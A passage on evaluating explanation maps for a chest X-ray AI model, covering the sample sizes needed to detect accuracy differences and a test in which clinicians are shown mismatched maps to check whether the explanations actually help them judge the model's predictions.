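With 200 readings, the two-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. An 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between 81 and 79 percent requires about 6,300 independent readings per version, while a ten-point difference requires about 280. A single hospital can therefore rule out a large harm from the maps, but needs a joint trial with other hospitals to establish a small benefit.

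A simulated session can also test whether doctors use what the map shows. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test for insulin doses. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the contributions of the features and did not tell the clinicians that the explanations were faulty. The hospital could do the same in training cases by showing some doctors maps from other patients' X-rays. If doctors follow the model just as often with the wrong maps as with the right ones, the maps are not helping them check its predictions. The hospital should then show doctors the predictions without maps and give the maps only to the developers.
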